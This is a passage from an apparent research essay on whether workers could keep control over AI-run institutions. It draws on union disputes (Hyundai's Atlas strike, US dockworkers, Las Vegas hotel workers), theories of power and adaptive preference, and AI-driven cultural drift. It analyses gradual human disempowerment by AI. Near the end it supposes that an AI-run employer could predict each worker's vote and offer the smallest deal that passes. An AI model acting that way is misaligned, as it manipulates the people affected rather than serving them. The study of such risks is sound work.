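Some organisers are trying to bring the two sides together. In June, Labor Notes (2026) held a conference session on finding common ground over data centres, with a moderator from the Baltimore teachers' union and a speaker from the IBEW. By December, a few leaders of building unions had begun to compromise with opponents. Stephen Lerner's *It's Time for Labor To Join the Fight Against Data Centers* (Portside, 2026) calls on the whole labour movement to oppose data centres.

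Builders could join a common campaign without giving up their work. Their unions could support a new site on the condition that AI companies accept limits on how customers use AI on employees. That would be a demand over control, and builders would give up much less than in a boycott. None of the agreements described above is reported to contain such a condition.

The AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, already does something similar through politics by asking states to restrict AI surveillance of workers and require human oversight of health-care decisions. NABTU is one of its largest members, according to Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026), so unions that help to build data centres also belong to a federation that wants to limit what employers do with them. Supporting such laws is easier for builders than striking because they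 lose no pay, so it is also a weaker test of their solidarity.

The best example of manual workers using their leverage to help desk workers is the 2023 Hollywood screenwriters' strike. It lasted nearly five months and was partly over AI, and the actors went on strike too before it ended. Park and Tegmark note that the writers won significant protections. Some of the Teamsters who drive the film industry's trucks refused to cross the writers' picket lines, and productions that could not get their equipment had to stop filming. Software was not about to replace those drivers, and they did not need a theory of gradual disempowerment to support the writers.

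This was easier for the drivers than it would be for an electrician on a data-centre site. The drivers and writers worked in the same industry, often on the same productions. The drivers' contract protected people who would not cross a picket line, and each refusal could stop a day's filming. American law generally forbids a union to strike against its own employer to put pressure on a different company, so builders could not lawfully walk off OpenAI's campus because an insurer had replaced its clerks. The haulage firm's drivers and dispatchers are closer to the Hollywood case, since they have the same employer and know one another. They could negotiate a joint contract that requires a minimum number of human dispatchers while the dispatchers still have jobs to bargain over.

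## Could cultural drift remove the wish to resist?

Suppose that ten years after the haulage firm's last human dispatcher left, most of the drivers have only ever worked for software. They may know exactly how the firm runs, trust their colleagues and belong to a union, and still see no reason to want a person in charge. *Cultural drift* is a gradual, unchosen change in shared beliefs and values, influenced here by content that AI makes or selects. If it took away the drivers' wish for control, they would still have physical leverage but no reason to use it to seek control.

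### Ideas that no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues treat culture, in which they include beliefs and habits as well as art and media, as a population of competing ideas. They argue that culture has stayed roughly compatible with human welfare because, until now, every idea has needed people to hold it and pass it on. Useful ideas, such as a recipe or a way of settling quarrels, helped the communities that held them and so spread further. Ruinous ideas could do only limited damage, because communities that followed them tended to lose out to rivals, and the ideas died out with those communities.

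AI systems that write, recommend and summarise could change which ideas spread. They might favour ideas that are easy for AI to process and repeat, whether or not they benefit people. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Some models from other companies can now adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because AI models reproduce it easily.

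AI could also speed up cultural change. A system can test thousands of versions of a message and find the most addictive or divisive one before people have learned to distrust it. Societies took many years to develop what Kulveit and colleagues call cultural "antibodies" against email spam and social media addiction, and may have less time to adapt to AI.

This does not imply that people will come to like taking orders from software. Faster cultural selection could equally favour outrage, and Kulveit and colleagues expect more polarising political stories. Workers who read such stories might strike more often.

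Competition between communities, which Kulveit and colleagues regard as a long-standing safeguard against harmful ideas, would also give little protection here, even if culture remained entirely human. An idea that made drivers ill would hurt any firm that needed them, but a depot where everyone believed that software makes a perfectly good boss might take business from one where drivers kept striking. Competition could therefore remove the wish for control.

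### What AI has done to language

Researchers have measured AI's effect on culture partly by counting words, and *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) summarises several of these studies. Words that ChatGPT overuses, such as "delve" and "meticulous", abruptly became more common after its release in about 740,000 hours of podcasts and 360,000 academic talks. One analysis attributed the rise to ChatGPT after comparing it with an estimate of how usage would have developed without the model. Researchers also estimate that language models processed at least 13.5% of the biomedical abstracts published on PubMed in 2024, and that the share of AI-modified content in computer science papers had reached 22% by September of that year.

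The evidence from unscripted speech is weaker. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) found that speakers' word choices had moved only moderately towards those of AI models, and only for some words. The use of "delve" did not increase significantly. The researchers could not rule out that people were already adopting these words and the models merely amplified the trend.

The models' frequent use of these words seems to come from training on human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers. If so, the raters' tastes may have spread through a chatbot into the speech of people who never met them, without anyone planning it. This is a small example of the process Kulveit and colleagues describe.

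Adopting words typical of ChatGPT is also very different from losing the will to resist. A shop steward can use those words in a notice calling a strike. Word counts cannot show whether people's opinions have become more alike, let alone whether they still want a say at work. To find that out, researchers would have to ask the same workers every year who should make decisions in their workplace, and compare heavy users of AI with similar people who rarely use it. The experiments on AI persuasion did measure opinions, but most of the effect of a single conversation faded within months.

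### Power over what people want

Social scientists disagreed about whether the powerful can make people content with too little long before chatbots existed. In *Power* (2005), the political theorist Steven Lukes distinguished three views of power. In the warehouse example, the employer exercises power on the first view when workers demand the director's return and lose. On the second view, it also exercises power when it keeps the subject off the agenda, for example by restricting staff meetings to pay and safety. Lukes added a third view, which includes cases where workers never form the demand because something has shaped what they want. He called this "the supreme exercise of power" and thought it could happen without anyone intending it.

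Critics objected that nobody can observe a demand that people don't make, so a researcher could call any contented group dominated. Lukes accepted that a researcher who makes this claim needs evidence that people would otherwise have wanted something else, and must identify what stopped them from wanting it.

His main example is Matthew Crenson's study of two neighbouring, equally polluted steel cities in Indiana with similar populations. East Chicago, which had several steel companies, acted against air pollution in 1949. Gary, where US Steel dominated the town, did not do so until 1962. The company seldom intervened, but its reputation for power discouraged people from raising the issue.

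Crenson's comparison is persuasive because hardly anyone wants to breathe dirty air. But it is better evidence that people kept quiet than that their wishes had changed, since residents of Gary may have wanted clean air all along and thought it useless to ask. It would also be harder to show that drivers "really" want a human dispatcher than that residents want clean air.

In *Power and Powerlessness* (1980), John Gaventa used Lukes's idea to explain why people in a poor Appalachian mining valley, on the border of Kentucky and Tennessee, seldom challenged those with power over them. In his account, repeated defeats taught people to expect defeat, and they eventually accepted their position in a way that outsiders could mistake for consent. A failed strike also discourages the next one in the regime-change game, but the workers there never stop wanting to win, whereas people in the valley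 may have lost some of their wish to resist.

Gaventa's later work gives more attention to resistance. In *Power and Powerlessness in an Appalachian Valley – revisited* (2019), he argued that commentators on rural support for Donald Trump had overlooked widespread resistance in Appalachia, past and present. *Power and Just Transitions*, by Gaventa and Schwartzman, returns to the same valley after coal's decline and describes a continuing popular struggle over its future, so whatever had kept people quiet there was not permanent.

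People may also lower their hopes without any influence from the powerful. The philosopher Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983), which Lukes discusses, is named after the fable of a fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Elster called the result an adaptive preference. For example, a driver who can't get a human dispatcher may decide that human dispatchers were never much good. Adaptive preferences form without the person noticing, whereas the Stoics advised deliberately training oneself to want less.

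Elster doubted that rulers could produce this kind of resignation on purpose, while Lukes saw no reason why they couldn't. An AI-run institution might not need to do it on purpose, because people's wishes may adapt by themselves if it makes the alternative unavailable for long enough.

Lukes also cites an example from the economist Amartya Sen. In 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, surveyors asked widows and widowers about their health. Women had significantly worse health and nutrition, yet only 2.5% of the widows said they were ill or in "indifferent" health, compared with 48.5% of the widowers. Sen concluded that people can learn to bear a burden so well that they overlook it. But a widow might also have seen no point in complaining to a stranger, or thought it unwise.

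### Resigned or afraid?

James Scott, who studied the Malaysian farmers' quiet evasion of the rice tithe, thought that people in such positions usually understand their situation well and stay quiet because speaking up is dangerous. In *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990), he contrasted the flattery that slaves and serfs offered their masters in public with what they said in the slave quarters or the tavern. He rejected the "thick" theory of false consciousness, in which people believe their subordination is right, and, for these settings, the "thin" theory, in which they merely believe it is inevitable. He argued that slaves and peasants rebelled fairly often and almost always failed, so if they misjudged their chances, they were too hopeful.

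Lukes replied that evidence that some people are pretending does not rule out that others are resigned, and that one person can be both defiant and resigned. He also pointed out that Scott's evidence came mostly from brutal systems. Scott himself thought that people are unlikely to obey willingly when they are openly forced to. By that reasoning, genuine acceptance is most likely in a comfortable, well-paid depot, where Scott's evidence is least useful.

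Scott also allowed exceptions. People may come to accept a low position if they expect to rise out of it, or if they have nowhere to talk freely. A firm could create that expectation by promoting a few drivers every year, and could prevent free talk by monitoring every conversation in the canteen.

Lukes suggests telling fear from resignation by watching what people do when the pressure on them eases, as it did in Czechoslovakia in 1968. People who were only afraid already know what they want and should act quickly, while resigned people first have to believe that something else is possible. Drivers who have never asked for a human dispatcher should therefore ask for one soon after the pressure eases if they were only afraid, but take longer if they were resigned.

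| Why the drivers are quiet | Anonymous survey | Guarantee against dismissal | News that another depot won a dispatcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| They are afraid | They want a dispatcher | They soon ask for one | They ask only if they feel safe |
| They are resigned | They say it doesn't matter | Little changes at first | Some begin to want one |
| They prefer the software | They say so | Nothing changes | Nothing changes |

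A union with members at many depots could negotiate a guarantee at some of them, chosen at random, and send the news to others. The test would be imperfect, because winning a guarantee might persuade resigned drivers that they could win other things, and because most depots would contain all three kinds of driver.

Knowing whether drivers are frightened or resigned would help the union decide how to spend its money. Frightened drivers need protection, such as a secret ballot, a strike fund or a law against dismissing strikers. They would gain little from a leaflet explaining what they already know. Resigned drivers don't want to strike, so a strike fund would be of little use to them. They need information, particularly evidence that people like them have won.

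Drivers who prefer the software may be right about their own interests, since it gets them home earlier and ended the old favouritism. A union that dismissed their view as false consciousness would need the kind of evidence Lukes asks for, and might lose their votes in the meantime.

### How the habit of organising survives

Britain's former coalfields show that a union tradition can outlive the industry that created it. For *The Persistence of Union Membership within the Coalfields of Britain* (2021), Beynon, Blakely and colleagues analysed almost 460,000 survey responses from employees between 2005 and 2018. In the coalfields, 32% were union members, compared with 25% elsewhere, although fewer than a thousand people in Britain still mined coal by 2018. Membership was also higher among people who had never had much to do with mining. In construction, shops, hotels and restaurants, 14.5%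 of employees in the coalfields were members, compared with 8.5% of those more than 100 km away.

After allowing for age, occupation, industry, workplace size and region, Beynon and colleagues found that the odds of union membership were still about a fifth lower outside the coalfields. That would reduce a 32% chance of being a member to about 28%. The effect weakened within a few kilometres of a coalfield's boundary. It was not statistically significant in the North East of England or the Strathclyde region of Scotland, which had other heavily unionised industries.

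British miners lost their last major strike, in 1984–85. People in Gaventa's valley learned from defeat to give up, but Beynon and colleagues think the British strike still strengthens support for unions. Almost all the remaining pits closed within ten years, which convinced people in the coalfields that the strikers had been right. Few people moved in or out, so families and neighbours kept telling the story. The effect of a defeat may depend on how people explain it afterwards.

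Families pass on union membership too. In *Family, place and the intergenerational transmission of union membership*, Bryson and Davies (2019) used a British survey that followed the same households over time. They found that parents' membership influenced whether young workers joined, particularly among daughters, those whose parents were both members, and those born where unions were strong.

Parents alone could not preserve a tradition for long, however. Let m be the share of one generation who are members. Suppose a share a of people with a union parent join, and a share b of everyone else. Then

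m(next) = a × m + b × (1 − m)

If 40% of members' children join and 20% of other children do, membership in one town falls from 80% of workers to 36% in the next generation and 27% in the one after. In a town that starts at 50%, it falls to 30% and then 26%. The gap between the towns shrinks from 30 points to six and then about one, even though members' children are always twice as likely to join. The tradition lasts longer if neighbours and colleagues also pass it on, as they seem to have done in the coalfields.

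The habit of organising could fade without any change in people's values. Beynon and colleagues describe a theory in which workers can judge a union's worth only by belonging to one or hearing from people who do. When membership falls, fewer people can recommend joining, so membership falls further. A young driver at a depot without a union might be willing to join one but never meet anyone who suggests it.

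### What people learn from a strike

Strikes can bring new members into unions. Hodder, Williams and colleagues studied 93 British civil service employers between 2007 and 2013 (*Does strike action stimulate trade union membership growth?*, 2017). About 22% more people joined the main union in months with a strike than in other months, and fewer left. When the union called a strike and then suspended it, recruitment was no higher than usual.

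This effect weakened over the seven years, and the union still lost about a fifth of its members. Where fewer than about 26% of staff belonged to the union, strikes did not significantly increase recruitment. A workforce that has lost the habit of organising may therefore struggle to rebuild it by striking.

Chile is a more hopeful case. In *Can strike action revitalize labour unions?*, Pérez-Ahumada and Godoy-Márquez examined the country's nine main industries and concluded that more frequent strikes were a major reason union membership rose from 13% of workers in 2007 to 19% in 2020. No significant pro-union reform explains the rise.

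Strikes have less consistent effects on people who only watch them. Hertel-Fernandez, Naidu and Reich (2020), in *Schooled by Strikes?*, found that the American teachers' strikes of 2018 increased parents' support for both the teachers and the labour movement. The following year, about 31,000 workers at the grocery chain Stop & Shop went on strike. *When Do Mass Labor Strikes Reshape the Public?* (2024) used people's distance from the nearest store to estimate the effect of contact with that strike, and found that contact made people more supportive of the strikers but no more likely to want a union at their own job. They may have thought the grocery workers' dispute had little to do with them.

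These studies do not follow individual strikers into later disputes. The closest evidence is the Hong Kong experiment, in which attending one protest made students more likely to attend another a year later, although their beliefs had not changed. Research on union membership also gives little reason to expect sudden change. *The Minimal Effects of Union Membership on Political Behavior* (Yan, 2025) found little evidence that joining a union consistently changes how Americans act politically. *A Switch or a Process?* (Hadziabdic and Baccaro) used Swiss and British data and found that attitudes change gradually, starting well before a person joins.

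### Wanting stronger unions without expecting them

Polls on unions suggest that Americans have not lost the wish for collective power. Most approve of unions, though few belong to one. Gallup's *Record-High 47% Want Unions to Have More Influence* (2026) reports that the share who want unions to have more influence has risen from 25% in 2009 to 47%. Approval is higher among adults under 35 (77%) than among those 55 and over (67%), according to Gallup's detailed results.

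These people have not adapted their wishes to what they expect to get. Only 27% expect unions to become stronger, while 39% expect them to become weaker. Support for stronger unions nearly doubled as membership fell, but it should have fallen too if most Americans behaved like Elster's fox.

Workers can approve of unions without trying to form one. Nearly half say they would vote for a union, yet the employers' law firm Fisher Phillips, in *Unions Reach Decades-High Approval Rating* (2026), finds that filings to organise new workplaces have been falling this year. This could be because workers fear their employer, doubt that a union would win anything, or have no colleague willing to start organising.

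The poll also covers unions in general, and people can want a strong union without caring whether a person or a program runs the firm. Union members favoured more influence for unions by 73% to 13%, but Gallup's question did not specify what the influence should be for, and many members may have been thinking of their pay.

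## What happened when physical workers acted against automation?

The union at Hyundai Motor, South Korea's largest carmaker, has nearly 40,000 members, and a strike can reduce production by thousands of cars a day. In 2026 the union used that power partly to demand a veto over humanoid robots, before any had started work in a Korean plant. It did not get the veto, but it won money, some new jobs and a promise of information.

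### The warning

The robot is Atlas, made by Boston Dynamics, an American company that Hyundai controls. Hyundai showed the production version at a Las Vegas trade fair in early January and said it would start work at the group's new factory in the US state of Georgia in 2028. According to The Next Web's *Hyundai workers vote to strike over robot fears* (2026), the group plans to build up to 30,000 robots a year by then, and more than 25,000 will go to Hyundai's and Kia's own plants. They will sort parts first and do assembly later.

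On 22 January the union replied in a letter that Reuters saw. ARY News' *Hyundai Motor's Korean union warns of humanoid robot plan* (2026) quotes the union's condition that without an agreement "not a single robot using new technology" could enter the workplace. This is a demand for control, because it would allow robots but give workers a say in when and how they are introduced.

The union had also worked out why Hyundai might want the robots. 김 (2026), in *현대차 노조, 아틀라스 제동…“노사 합의 없인 1대도 안돼*, reports its reasoning that keeping one position staffed around the clock takes three workers, who cost about 300 million won a year ($204,000), while a robot costs only its upkeep once the company has bought it. The Korea Times (2026) puts that upkeep at up to 14 million won a year. The national metalworkers' union, to which the Hyundai branch belongs, says each robot will cost less than two years of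 a worker's wage, or under about 200 million won. A robot that could replace all three workers would then pay for itself in about eight months:

200 / (300 − 14) ≈ 0.7 years

That assumes a machine that can do everything an assembly worker does, but Hyundai plans to start Atlas on sorting parts. The union could still see the incentive without an exact figure. It also complained that two Korean plants were short of work because Hyundai had moved production to Georgia, where the company plans to raise capacity from under 100,000 vehicles a year to more than 500,000 by 2028.

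These workers noticed the threat two years before the first robot was due in Georgia. Hyundai had made it easy to notice by presenting a humanoid robot on stage and announcing a date and a production target. The haulage firm's scheduling software would be harder to notice because it would have no such public launch.

The union also noticed something narrower than the loss of control that workers would have to recognise in gradual disempowerment. It thought managers and shareholders were using robots to cut labour costs, and objected that they were doing so without its agreement. Nothing in the reported letter suggests it thought anyone was losing control to AI.

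### Sixty hours of strikes

Pay talks began on 6 May, and on 24 June the union's members voted on whether to strike. *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment* (Lee, 2026) reports that more than 86% of members voted in favour, while The Next Web gives 92%. Both figures can be right if 92% is the share of votes cast and about 94% of members voted. Publishing the result also made the members' readiness to strike common knowledge.

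Robots were one issue among several. The union asked for "guaranteed employment and working conditions related to AI", which it had not done in any earlier pay round. It also wanted a bonus worth 30% of the previous year's net profit, higher base pay and retirement at 65 instead of 60. A Chinese trade report, 虎嗅网's *第一场“人类大战人形机器人”，发生在汽车工厂* (2026), describes the older issues as the main ones.

According to the same report, much of a Hyundai worker's income depends on hours worked, so robots could reduce it by cutting overtime long before anyone lost a job. The union therefore wanted fixed monthly salaries for some workers. On 8 July the company and the union reportedly agreed to commission research on the idea (황 (2026), in *현대차 노사, '시급제→월급제' 임금체계 개편 검토*).

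Hyundai workers first stopped work on 13 July. For most of the next six weeks they worked only part of each shift, and on 21 August they held their first full-day strike in ten years. The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026) reports 60 hours of strikes, or 120 hours of disruption across the two daily shifts, and cites industry sources who estimate that Hyundai lost production of about 55,200 vehicles.

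Estimates of the lost sales differ by more than a factor of two. The same industry sources put them at over 2.3 trillion won ($1.7 billion), and CBT News reports an industry estimate of over 2 trillion. *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production* (Lee, 2026) gives more than 1 trillion. Divided among 55,200 vehicles, the highest estimate is about 42 million won ($30,000) each, a plausible price for a new car. The lowest is only 18 million each, so it probably covers fewer vehicles or allows for some that Hyundai could build later. A 16-hour strike the year before cost about 400 billion won, and at that rate 60 hours would cost 1.5 trillion.

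Even the highest figure is only about 5% of what Hyundai sold in the first three months of the year. Lost sales also overstate the damage, because Hyundai doesn't buy steel for cars it doesn't build. But the workers had picked a good moment. Operating profit had already fallen by 30.8% under American tariffs, and Hyundai was about to launch new models it needed for a recovery.

Negotiators reached a deal on 25 August, and members ratified it on 31 August. Choi (2026), in *Hyundai Motor union approves tentative wage agreement, with 61.55% in favor*, reports 19,183 votes for and 11,914 against. Another 8,472 of the 39,638 members did not vote, so about 48% of all members supported the deal, compared with more than 86% for the strike in June. The count does not show whether those who opposed the deal wanted more money, more protection from robots or different union leaders.

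### What the strikes bought

The company's offer in mid-July, as 虎嗅网 describes it, makes it possible to see roughly what changed during the strikes.

| | Union's demand | Offer in mid-July | Settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly base pay | up 149,600 won | up 89,000 won | up 100,000 won |
| Bonus | 30% of net profit | 350% of monthly pay, 10 million won and 15 shares | 400% of monthly pay, 12.7 million won and 15 shares |
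| Retirement | at 65 | not reported | at 65, if the law changes |
| Jobs | guarantees as AI arrives | not reported | 500 production workers hired by the end of 2028 |
| Robots | none without agreement | not reported | shared information and a joint response to new technology |

At an average base pay of about 40 million won a year, the settlement was worth about 4.5 million won ($3,300) more to each worker in the first year than the July offer, mostly in bonuses. Sixty hours on strike would have cost a worker about 1 million won in base pay. If the strikes caused the improvement, members gained more than they lost, though Hyundai might have raised its offer a little anyway.

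The strikes seem to have changed much less on robots. Reuters, which saw the agreement, reported that its only provision on AI and jobs was a promise to discuss employment when the company introduces new businesses (AsiaOne, *Hyundai Motor's union reaches preliminary wage deal, averting more strikes*, 2026). Hyundai said both sides now regarded physical AI and robotics as essential to its survival. The promise gives workers warning and a chance to object, but the company can still install robots after hearing their objections.

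Even this concession may have come before the strikes. On 6 July, a week before the first stoppage, 이데일리's *현대차 노사 '미래 협약'…AI·배터리·공장 운영까지 노조와 협의한다* (2026) reported that the two sides were close to a special agreement to consult the union on AI, batteries and the running of electric-car plants. If that draft became the final text, six weeks of lost production raised the bonus and perhaps secured the hires, but brought the union no closer to the veto.

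권 and 황 (2026), in *로봇 공장 만든다면서 생산직 500명 채용···현대차 노사 묘한 타협*, call the result a curious compromise in which the company got automation and the union got jobs. More than 2,000 production workers retire every year, so over two years the 500 recruits would replace only about one in eight of them. Unless Hyundai also hires by other routes, it could lose some 3,500 production workers in that time without dismissing anybody. Robots could fill the vacancies as workers retired, and the remaining workers would have no dismissals to protest against.

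The same retirements may help explain why members accepted the deal. At 2,000 retirements a year, about a quarter of today's members will have left within five years, and Hyundai has set no date for using Atlas in Korea. A 58-year-old who expects to retire in 2028 would get the full bonus but little benefit from a veto. Such members could reasonably prefer the money, and they vote alongside 30-year-old colleagues who may have to work beside the robots for decades.

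A more favourable reading is that the union did not need to win a veto over robots in 2026, because none were about to be installed. It has postponed a dispute over regular bonuses to next year's talks, where it could raise the robots again before the first Atlas starts in Georgia. The company also agreed to withdraw its requests to seize assets in its damages claims against the union. This concession is unrelated to robots, but it lowers the cost of another strike.

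World Socialist Web Site's *Hyundai autoworkers' union in South Korea imposes sellout contract* (2026) takes the harshest view, accusing union officials of limiting the stoppages to protect the company. It dismisses the promised hiring as worthless because Hyundai has cut nearly 10,000 jobs in a decade. The site opposes established unions in general, and the loss of 55,200 vehicles is evidence against its claim that officials limited the strike to protect Hyundai. But leaders and members can want different things, and a leader with a deadline for a deal may find it much easier to secure a bonus than a veto.

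Hyundai's robot plans have continued to grow since the vote. In November, *현대차 아틀라스, 반도체 공장 간다···로봇 사업 외연 확장* (권, 2026) reported that Boston Dynamics and the chip maker GlobalFoundries would test Atlas in chip production from 2027. The Hyundai union can stop car plants in Korea, but Atlas will be trained in Georgia and in other companies' factories, where the union has no members who could strike. A veto over robots entering the Korean plants would not have prevented that training.

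### The dockworkers' second deadline

Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf Coasts kept more control over machines than Hyundai's workers gained. In June 2024 their union, the International Longshoremen's Association, broke off talks after learning that a terminal in Mobile, Alabama, was using an automatic gate to process lorries without union labour. The union's contract already banned fully automated terminals, which gave members something definite to watch for, and the union treated this one gate as a breach.

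About 45,000 dockworkers walked out on 1 October 2024 at ports from Maine to Texas. They went back after three days, when employers offered pay rises of about 62% over six years. The two sides had not agreed on automation, so they extended the old contract until 15 January 2025 and kept talking. They reached a deal a week before that deadline without a second strike, and almost 99% of the workers who voted approved it in February. The new contract keeps the ban on full automation but lets employers introduce some semi-automated equipment if they provide union jobs with it.

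The order of the talks probably mattered. Once the dockworkers had agreed on pay, automation was the main issue left, and the employers could no longer offer a bigger pay rise in exchange for freedom to automate. The dockworkers could still threaten another strike, and the threat was credible because they had just held one. At Hyundai the order seems to have been reversed, with technology nearly settled before the strikes and money still under negotiation at the end.

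The dockworkers had other advantages. They were defending an existing limit, which is usually easier than winning a new one. Few cargo owners could switch quickly to other ports, so the workers held the kind of choke point that Silver saw in car assembly lines. In December, President-elect Donald Trump publicly took their side. Still, the workers did not win a veto over all new equipment, and the guarantee of jobs beside cranes did not give them a say in what the port is for.

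### Who decides which room comes next

The dispute most relevant to an AI-run institution is about cleaning hotel rooms. Housekeepers in Las Vegas used to get a paper list and choose their own order, switching between lightly used rooms and the heavy work of rooms guests had just left. Then employers gave them an app that showed one room at a time. It sent them to important guests' rooms first, wherever those were, so they pushed loaded carts back along corridors they had already walked.

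Harrison (2026), in *UNITE HERE report shows workers can take on tech giants and win*, describes how UNITE HERE, which represents hotel and casino workers, demanded a right to negotiate over any future technology rather than fight each device separately. It made the demand in 2018, when contracts covering nearly 100,000 hotel workers were about to expire. Employers would have to announce new technology up to six months in advance, explain what it did and bargain before using it. The clause covers software and AI as well as robots, and technology that changes a job as well as technology that removes one. It also reserves newly created jobs for union members, with training paid for by the employer.

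The employers resisted. According to the union's former president, technology was the last issue settled in Las Vegas, where workers were preparing to strike, and at the Marriott chain, where they did strike. Such clauses covered about a quarter of the union's members by the end of 2019 and now cover about two-thirds.

The Las Vegas housekeepers later collected their own data on the app's routes and won back the right to plan their work, a small decision that software had been making. None of the reported terms at Hyundai returned any decision to workers. When casinos brought in automatic drink dispensers, drinks servers documented the bartending work they were still doing and won the largest arbitration awards in the union's history, which made the machines a poor investment.

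The hotel housekeepers could feel the loss of control without any theory about AI, because they had to walk extra corridors, and each knew that her colleagues were doing the same. Workers would find it much harder to fight for the director in the software-run warehouse, because abolishing that post doesn't make anyone's physical work harder. A clause that requires notice of new technology could help, since the employer has to announce a change that workers might otherwise not see. But the employer still only has to bargain, and a union that isn't ready to strike may achieve no more than Hyundai's did.

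A newspaper that supports the labour movement took this account from the union's own report, and neither had much reason to dwell on failures. The report does not show how often employers gave notice and then went ahead as planned.

### How the disputes compare

| | Hyundai, 2026 | US dockworkers, 2024–25 | US hotel workers, since 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What workers knew | The company's dates and targets for robots, and what they might save | A terminal was already using an automatic gate | An app was already dictating their routes |
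| How they were organised | One union with nearly 40,000 members at one employer | One union for ports along two coasts | One union for many employers, with contracts expiring together |
| What they demanded | No robot without agreement; job guarantees; higher pay | A stricter ban on automation; higher pay | Notice of all new technology and bargaining before its use |
| What they won | Pay, 500 hires, information and discussion | Pay, the existing ban and jobs tied to new equipment | The right to bargain; in Las Vegas, control over the order of work |

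All three groups acted while the employer still needed them, and Hyundai's workers did so before they had encountered any humanoid robots. This counts against the prediction that manual workers will notice automation only when it is too late to resist. However, all three groups already had strong unions, with officials whose job includes reading the company's announcements. Food couriers have gone on strike without such unions, but mostly over pay.

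The disputes also suggest that the form of a demand over control affects whether it survives bargaining. Hyundai's union asked for a complete veto over machines that would arrive years later, in the same talks in which it asked for a large bonus. The hotel workers asked for a procedure that required little of the employer when it signed, and later applied it to particular devices when they had evidence of what those devices did. Three cases are too few to separate the effect of the demand from that of the industry, the country or the law.

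Workers can sometimes win higher pay without giving up control, as the dockworkers did when they won a very large rise and kept their ban. Members can also use the money to defend their control later, by putting some of it into a strike fund. Trading control for money becomes dangerous when it is permanent, as it would be if Hyundai's workers took bonuses each year while retirement reduced their numbers, until the company no longer needed those who remained.

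### Disputes that never began

Famous disputes probably make workers' chances look better than they are. Suppose 1,000 workplaces bring in new robots or scheduling software. At 950, the workers complain but keep working. At the other 50 they start a dispute, and at 30 of those they win something. Someone who read only about the disputes in the news would think workers succeed 60% of the time, but they won something at only 3% of the workplaces. The real numbers are unknown because nobody records the cases where workers did not strike.

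Not all the missing cases count against the workers. Some employers may have dropped plans for robots because they expected trouble, which is the kind of influence Friedrich described. Researchers could make some progress by starting from the technology instead of the dispute. For example, they could list every site where a company installed a certain scheduling system, then find out at how many workers objected, organised or won a change. UNITE HERE's notice clauses ought to be producing such a list.

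People ran all these employers, so the disputes are limited evidence about AI-run institutions. Hyundai's managers had launch dates to meet, and when the strikes ended a company official apologised to shareholders, customers and suppliers. The risk of embarrassment might have less effect on an AI system's decisions, or the system might concede sooner if it calculated that a strike was costing more than the demand would. It would probably be better at finding the cheapest offer workers would accept. Hyundai's deal passed with about 3,600 more votes than it needed for a majority of the ballots cast. A system that could predict each worker's vote might have offered a smaller bonus and still won by a few dozen votes.

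## Would recognition come in time, and what could bring it forward?

Physical workers could lose their leverage before they see a reason to use it. Each robot an institution installs makes it less dependent on them, and they may not recognise a loss of control until its effects become clear. Hyundai's union acted two years before the first humanoid robot was due, but workers without union officials to read the company's announcements might act much later.

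### Leverage falls while recognition rises

Some invented numbers for the haulage firm illustrate how little delay it would take. Suppose robots take over the driving at a steady rate, so that after y years the share that still needs people is

leverage = 100% − 10% × y

The drivers start to recognise the loss of control only after a delay of d years, and from then on the share who recognise it is

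recognition = 15% × (y − d)

A strike can stop the firm until year 6, while the firm still needs people for at least 40% of the driving. It also needs 45% of the drivers to recognise the loss of control, which takes three years from when they first begin to notice. If they begin to notice in year d, both conditions hold from year d + 3 until year 6, which is 3 − d years.

| Delay before recognition begins | Enough drivers recognise the loss | Drivers can stop the firm until | Both hold for |
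|---|---|---|---|
| None | Year 3 | Year 6 | 3 years |
| 1 year | Year 4 | Year 6 | 2 years |
| 2 years | Year 5 | Year 6 | 1 year |
| 3 years | Year 6 | Year 6 | no time |
| None, but robots spread twice as fast | Year 3 | Year 3 | no time |

The drivers also need time to organise. Amazon's Staten Island workers voted for a union in 2022 and still had no contract in October 2026, a longer wait than any period in the table.

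The illustration assumes that recognition rises independently of the robots' share of the driving. If drivers notice only what they can see robots doing, recognition might instead match that share. Enough drivers would then recognise the loss once robots did 45% of the driving, and they could stop the firm until robots did 60%. They would have 18 months to act if the robots' share grew by ten percentage points a year, or about five months if the number of robots doubled every year. If enough drivers noticed only when the share reached 60%, introducing the robots more slowly would not help, because the drivers would notice just as they lost the power to stop the firm.

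Workers' leverage may not fall steadily, however. If robots could drive on motorways but not reverse into a crowded yard at night, a few yard drivers could still hold up every lorry. They would find it easier to act together than a thousand drivers would, for the reasons Olson gave about small groups. But they could lose that leverage within months of robots becoming able to reverse into crowded yards.

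### When AI directs human hands

Whether recognition would come in time depends largely on how long AI-run institutions would go on needing people. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, expect AI to take over mental work first, because that work needs no machinery and there is more data to learn from. They divide what follows into three stages. First, AI directs human manual workers, then robots replace those workers and build more robots, and finally very small machines do the building.

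Only the first stage gives workers physical leverage. During this stage, people might wear phones with cameras and microphones so that an AI can watch them work and tell them how to do it better. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that physical output could rise about tenfold. They expect individual workers to become about twice as productive, organisations to become about three times as productive, and the number of manual workers to double as people leave office jobs (2 × 3 × 2 = 12, rounded down). They don't say exactly how long the stage would last, but think this growth could happen "within a few years".

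Recognition should be easier in such a workplace than at the haulage firm, where software took six years to gain control. A loader who takes instructions through an earpiece all day would almost certainly notice that they come from an AI. The divide between office and manual workers might also narrow, since some of the loaders would be former dispatchers and clerks who had lost those jobs to AI.

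But workers could lose leverage during this stage even if no robots arrived. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that people may become more interchangeable when AI directs their movements. With twice as many people looking for manual work, a former accountant following an AI's instructions through an earpiece could replace a striker with twenty years' experience. The institution would still need manual workers, but it would depend much less on its current staff.

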